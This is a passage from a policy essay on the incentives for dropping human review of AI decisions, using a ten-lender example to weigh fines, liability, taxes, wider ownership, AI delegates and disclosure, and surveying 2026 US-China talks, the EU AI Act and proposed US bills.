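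Substitutes made it cheaper to give up CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing replacements that it could expect to sell at a higher price, so switching wasn't much of a sacrifice.

Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about six years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Detecting the rise didn't require China's permission, because the gas spreads through the atmosphere and can be measured from other countries.

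An agreement to keep people in charge of lending, or of weapons, would have few of these advantages. Most of the harm from dropping human review falls on others, and dropping it leaves no physical trace that a rival could measure from across the border. The closest substitute would be AI that performs as well as competing systems but that people can still follow and overrule. If that existed at a similar price, an agreement might be fairly easy to reach.

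### What the US and China said and wrote down in 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments then published written outcomes, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI. The two countries said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

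The two texts use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Neither passage limits what either country may build or use. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other.

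The channel can still be useful. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Fujimoto and Benz similarly argue for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than limits, because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. Either side can use a hotline to keep a false alarm from becoming a crisis, but not to find out whether the other has taken people out of its decisions.

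Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An army could meet the narrower version by having a general approve an operation and letting AI choose every target in it.

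The Chinese government's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI. It reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI always under human control, but it doesn't present this as a joint commitment. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as favoring different approaches. By late November, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

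Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. That is hard to accept, because competition is the main reason an army would want to remove the person. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected these limits to test the improvement in relations.

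The talks support part of Davidson's argument. The leaders are few, they know about the danger, and they keep meeting, with another summit planned for mid-December in Miami. But so far they have agreed in writing only to talk, with no terms an inspector could check and no consequence for breaking the agreement.

### Whether the path of technology is a choice

Some people think all such agreements will fail in the end. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate whole jobs, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for work there. They have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the argument still deserves an answer.

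Barnett and colleagues infer from repeated inventions that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that competition leads people to it. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies, despite having had no contact for over 10,000 years.

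They also argue that restraint is harder when a technology is valuable, gives an advantage quickly and has no close substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The Montreal Protocol fits this theory well. They think one generation of restraint on human cloning is weak evidence against it, because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI that replaces workers would be valuable, quick to give an advantage and hard to substitute. Giving workers better tools would not be enough, in their view, because the workers would remain a bottleneck that a fully automated rival doesn't have.

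The theory is plausible, but it is mainly about whether people develop a technology. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. For example, the US and the Soviet Union both built nuclear weapons, then agreed to limit their numbers and to destroy a whole class of missiles. A requirement for human review also regulates use, since a lender can have the best model and still employ someone who can overrule it.

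In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that the course of technology is not fully determined and that people can steer it by developing some kinds sooner than others. The order could matter here because if AI that people can supervise becomes cheap before AI that they can't, supervision starts with an advantage, though competition may wear it away.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more careful version of determinism. He argued that economic and military competition can force societies along particular paths, because those that choose differently lose ground to those that don't. This works best as an account of large systems over long periods. People at a single company make real choices over five years, but such choices may cancel out across many countries over two centuries. Jedlička's complaint that *Gradual Disempowerment* is too determinist is therefore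 more convincing about the next few years than about the next few generations. If competition limits societies' choices, an agreement that actually weakens competition should restore some of them.

Believing that full automation is inevitable can make an agreement harder to keep. Suppose the ten firms all knew that review would end in ten years. In the tenth year, every firm would drop review, because there would be no later year in which to punish it for cheating. The firms would foresee this, so they would have no reason to keep their promise in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If the firms think only that review will end some day, there may always be a next year in which to punish cheating, so the promise can hold.

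## Choosing measures that change the incentives

A government could make the ten firms keep their loan officers even if the firms never learned to trust one another. It would have to lower what a firm gains by dropping human review, make the firm bear more of the harm, or change what its rivals do. The usual proposals differ a good deal in which of these they achieve:

| Measure | What it changes | What would preserve review in the ten-firm example |
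|---|---|---|
| Required human decisions, with a fine | The removal gain | A fine above £8 million, if inspectors catch a quarter of cheats |
| Liability | The firm's own share of the harm | Making each firm pay for more than 22% of the harm it does to others |
| Tax on AI revenue | Neither, unless it funds a subsidy | A subsidy above £2 million a year for each firm that keeps review |
| Limits on what AI systems may own | Which rivals can exist | Nothing, since people own all ten firms |
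| Wider ownership of capital | The owners' share of the harm | Owners with shares in all ten firms, and managers who obey them |
| AI delegates | What the others do | A contract that no firm gains by staying out of |

### Required human decisions

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Sahoo argues that governments should reserve some important choices for people even where AI would choose better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it (*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, 2026). In Sahoo's simulation, weaker safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, only postpone the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. Those figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they aren't a forecast.

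If a rule forbids all ten firms from dropping review, the argument that won at the lender's meeting no longer applies. But each firm would still gain £2 million a year by secretly breaking the rule. If inspectors have a 25% chance of catching the breach, the firm would pay a quarter of the fine on average, so the fine has to exceed £8 million to outweigh the gain.

A clever firm wouldn't dismiss all its officers. It would keep a couple to click "approve", at a cost of about £0.1 million a year, and look much more respectable to an inspector. Suppose that cuts the chance of detection to 5%:

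| What the firm does | Gain per year (£ million) | Chance of detection | Fine must exceed (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses its officers | 2.0 | 25% | 8 |
| Keeps a couple to click "approve" | 1.9 | 5% | 38 |
| Dismisses its officers, with unregulated rivals abroad | 4.0 | 25% | 16 |
| Keeps a couple to click, with unregulated rivals abroad | 3.9 | 5% | 78 |

Improving inspection would probably work better than raising the fine, since a lender may not have £38 million. A fine that is too small can encourage the behaviour it is meant to deter. In an experiment from 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some Israeli day-care centres charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they regarded the fine as a price.

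Hospitals provide some evidence that a staffing rule can bind competitors. California has required a minimum number of nurses per patient since 2004. Andrew Cook and colleagues found in 2012 that hospitals below the standard increased their nurse staffing, but that their patients' outcomes didn't improve more than those at other hospitals. So a law can keep people employed despite their cost, but it may not bring the benefits its supporters wanted from keeping them.

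### A rival outside the jurisdiction

Lenders in another country, not covered by the rule, would weaken it just as outsiders weaken a voluntary agreement. If they take £2 million a year in business from each firm that keeps review, a firm gains £4 million by breaking the rule, so the fine has to double to £16 million. If they take £7 million, the ten firms gain nothing from the rule and would probably lobby against it, with some justification.

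Fines don't work on firms that move abroad to avoid them. If a lender can move for less than £4 million a year and keep its customers, it will, however large the fine.

The government can avoid much of this by applying the rule based on where the customer is, so that a foreign lender has to employ reviewers if it wants to lend to the bakery. The EU's AI Act takes this approach, covering companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. This works for loans because the government can deny the lender access to its market, but it wouldn't work on a rival army, which doesn't need that access.

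Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to "serve mostly as stopgaps", though possibly important ones until more durable measures exist. The more value is lost to a limit, the more a company gains by evading it. And if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have lost the most control. Their view seems right for expensive limits. But a rule that costs firms little could last much longer, and the cost of human review depends on how well people and AI work together.

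### Liability

In the example, a firm that drops review does £10 million of harm, of which £9 million falls on the other nine firms. If courts made it pay for a fraction *f* of that £9 million, its own cost would rise from £1 million to £(1 + 9*f*) million. The firm would keep review if this exceeded the £3 million it gains by dropping it, which requires *f* to be above two-ninths, or about 22%. Winning full damages in one case out of four would therefore be enough for victims to change the firm's decision, but one in five would be too few.

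Several American politicians want to make such lawsuits easier. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The baker is a third party because she made no agreement with the company that built the lender's model.

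There is reasonable evidence that liability makes people more careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that traffic deaths rose by about 6% where American states limited drivers' liability for accidents. They also found that more insurance led to more deaths, presumably because insured drivers have less to lose. A lender could also buy liability insurance. Liability would then preserve review only if the insurer charged more to lenders without review.

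Companies can also protect themselves from lawsuits by moving hazardous work into firms with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that this practice had raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A lender could likewise put its AI lending into a subsidiary with few assets. Governments can respond by requiring companies to provide a deposit or insurance in advance. Texas did this with oil and gas producers. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that many of the small, risky producers left the business and environmental damage fell.

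Liability is weakest where the harm has many causes. If property prices fall because ten lenders made the same mistake, a homeowner will struggle to prove how much of her loss each lender caused. A fine for dropping human review avoids this difficulty, because an inspector has to prove only that nobody was reading the files.

### Taxes on AI

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, both to give people an income and to subsidise human participation in key sectors. Only the subsidy would help the lender's officers keep their jobs.

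A tax on profits doesn't affect a firm's choice about whether to keep review. If the government takes half of all profits, a firm that drops review still gains £1 million, down from £2 million. A tax on AI fees gives firms a reason to use less AI, but not to check the AI they use. The lender pays £0.4 million a year to run its model, so a 50% tax would add £0.2 million whether or not anybody reads the files.

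Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reached a similar conclusion with their model of firms that automate too much. Taxes on capital income and a universal basic income both failed to solve the problem, but a tax on each automated task solved it by charging each firm for the sales it cost the others. In the ten-firm example, the equivalent is a charge of more than £2 million a year for operating without review. A subsidy of the same size for keeping review would also work, and a £2 million levy on every firm would pay for it. But a firm could claim the subsidy for two officers who approve decisions without reviewing them, so the subsidy needs inspectors as much as the fine does.

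Governments could also stop taxing people more heavily than machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at over 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. If a tax cut made the lender's officers a fifth cheaper, *g* would fall from £3 million to £2.64 million. That isn't enough by itself, though it would matter to a firm that was close to indifferent.

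### Limits on what AI may own, and wider ownership by people

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting the assets that AI systems may own. This wouldn't change any of the numbers for the ten firms, which already have human owners. It is meant for a later stage, when AI-run companies might accumulate land, energy and political influence with no one able to hold them accountable.

England tried something similar with the Church, an owner that never died. From 1279, the Statutes of Mortmain barred people from giving land to the Church without permission, because that land never came back and the king lost the dues he collected when an owner died. Donors then gave land to friends, who held it for the Church's benefit. Parliament didn't close that loophole until 1391, and meanwhile the Crown sold exemptions. Likewise, if an AI were barred from owning a warehouse, a human could own it and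 sign whatever the AI sent her. The law would have to be based on who decides what happens to the warehouse, which brings back the problem of nominal oversight.

Wider ownership by people could help more in the case of the ten firms, mainly by changing owners' incentives rather than by giving people an income. An investor who owns only one of the firms gains £3 million and loses £1 million when it drops review. If she instead owned a tenth of all ten firms, she would get a tenth of the £3 million gain (£0.3 million) and bear a tenth of the £10 million harm (£1 million), so she would want every firm to keep its officers.

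Such owners may soften competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that American air fares were 3 to 7% higher because the same big investors owned shares in rival airlines, but later researchers have questioned the result. If it is correct, it is also a warning that investors who can stop companies from racing to drop review can stop them from competing on price. The scheme also fails if managers ignore their shareholders, or if most of the harm falls on people who own nothing.

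A public fund is the simplest way to spread ownership widely. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, but Alaskans could still vote the governor out.

### AI delegates

An AI delegate acts for one person, for example by negotiating or dealing with officials. Kulveit and colleagues include delegates among their ways to strengthen human influence, because a delegate could represent someone's interests faithfully and keep up with competition that people are too slow for. Some people think an AI that works as an extension of its user solves the whole problem, because it makes the user as fast as the machines and so nobody needs to replace them.

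Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this solves collective problems. Things can go badly for everyone even when each AI does exactly what its user asks. In the ten-firm example, a perfectly loyal delegate would correctly advise each firm to drop review.

The best reply is that delegates could bargain with one another. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI agents could make bargaining easy enough that people could settle many harms themselves, without waiting for a regulator. The baker's delegate might find every other baker the model had wrongly refused, and the bakers could then take their business elsewhere together.

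Even when bargaining is easy, firms are still tempted to let others make the sacrifice. Suppose the ten firms' delegates can write legally enforceable contracts. If all ten sign a promise to keep review, each gets 0. But if one refuses, the other nine still do better by keeping review (−1 each) than by giving it up (−7 each), and the one that refused gets 2. So every delegate tries to be the one that stays out. The stable outcome is four signatories. They get −6 each, barely better than the −7 they would get with no contract, so each knows that the deal will collapse if it leaves. The other six get −3 each and have no reason to join, since a fifth signatory would get −5. This outcome is better than having no contract, but far worse than a law that no firm can decline.

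AI agents that choose products on people's behalf may also favour the fastest seller. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market and found that such agents tended to take the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Newer models may compare offers more carefully. If they don't, a lender that waits for a loan officer to read each application would lose even more customers than it does today.

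### Whether forced disclosure changes what companies do

A duty to explain gives someone information, but it changes *g* and *d* only if that person can act on it. Studies of older disclosure laws are mostly consistent with this.

- **Drinking water.** Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts post a yearly quality report to their customers. In 2008, they reported that it had cut violations by 30 to 44%. Customers couldn't switch suppliers, but they could complain.
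- **Restaurants.** Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and a famous study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined this in 2019 and found that the fall mostly reflected the end of a salmonella outbreak.
- **Concrete.** Denmark began publishing the prices that concrete makers really charged in 1993, to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, apparently because the makers could now see whether a rival was undercutting them.
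- **Hiring software.** New York City has required audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers have to publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and it didn't if a person kept enough discretion over the decision.

The Danish case turned out badly for shoppers, but the published information did help competitors catch one another, which is a hopeful sign for anyone who wants rivals to keep a promise. The hiring law is closest to the lender's situation, and its results are discouraging.

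Disclosure alone would save the loan officers' jobs only if it cost the lender more than £2 million a year in lost business or reputation. Some customers might leave on learning that nobody reads their applications, but others would welcome getting an answer in four minutes.

California is running a larger experiment with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Under the law, developers of the most advanced models design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this as a way to produce evidence for later policies. That is a sensible aim when nobody knows which rules would work, but it is different from changing what companies do now. A coalition that includes the advocacy group ARI (2026) told Senate leaders in September that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding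 federal standards.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but the main ones don't apply yet. Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" their output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people with the authority to do this. Neither article requires a person to decide each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border officials.

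The EU postponed these duties in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to uses such as employment, education and credit assessment (listed by National Law Review). They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The credit category covers loans to individuals, so it probably protects a baker who borrows in her own name, but probably not her company.

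A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Critics quoted before the vote in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* thought postponement could weaken the law at a critical moment. The exemption also gives lenders an odd incentive to buy a model before December 2027 and then avoid improving it, though lenders in a competitive market may not be able to put off improvements for long.

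Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small firms). A €15 million fine, roughly £13 million, would deter one of the ten firms from dismissing its officers if inspectors caught a quarter of cheats. It wouldn't deter the firm that kept a couple of officers to click "approve".

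The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them, if the decision relied on a high-risk system. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, this right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an applicant probably can't make much use of the right before then. Even afterwards, the lender could still refuse the baker and would only have to explain its decision.

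The US has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the mildest. The July version set duties by the size of the developer, including audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called that version "a visibility bill at heart", though one with "a big stick attached". Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.
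- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties to the list. Most of this would start only after 18 months, though the power to halt a dangerous model would come almost at once.

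Sorting the provisions by what they do makes the differences clearer:

| Rule | Duties to inform or explain | What changes a company's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to understand the system | Fines, from December 2027 |
| EU, Article 86 | Explanation to the person affected | Very little |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation and reporting | Power to block dangerous models |
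| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluation | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Standards, penalties, liability and limits on growth |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act draft does the most to address competition, because its speed limit would apply to every American developer and each could expect the others to be bound by it. It would not cover Chinese developers unless the US could reach them through an agreement or by setting conditions on access to its market. None of the bills would directly help the loan officers, because the bills regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, not the businesses that use them.

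Companies affected by such rules will also try to shape them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The opinion piece *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Since this criticism concerns a company that says it wants to slow the race, a legislator might reasonably read any company's draft with some suspicion.

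### How to choose a measure

1. **Estimate *g* and *d*.** If *d* is already larger, the firm is making a mistake, and an audit may be enough.
2. **Ask whether anyone can trace the harm to one firm.** If so, liability can work, provided the firm has the money or has to insure. If many firms cause the harm together, a fine or a charge for dropping review is better.
3. **Work out the fine for the cheapest convincing fake.** Divide what the firm gains by faking review by the chance of catching it. If the firm couldn't pay the result, improve the inspections or require approval in advance.
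4. **Look for rivals that the rule doesn't reach.** If they need local customers, apply the rule to them as well. If they don't, the measure will probably need an international agreement.
5. **Decide in advance what would count as failure.** For example, the law could say that reviewers must catch a given share of errors that inspectors have planted, and that the regulator must publish the results.

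A measure has probably become a formality if inspectors check signatures but never test a decision, or if the same firms pay the same fine every year and budget for it. Repeatedly postponed deadlines are another bad sign, as are exemptions that cover most of the firms the rule was meant for. It also helps to ask the firms' competitors. If a lender that employs forty loan officers complains that it loses business by following the rule, nobody is enforcing the rule on the others.
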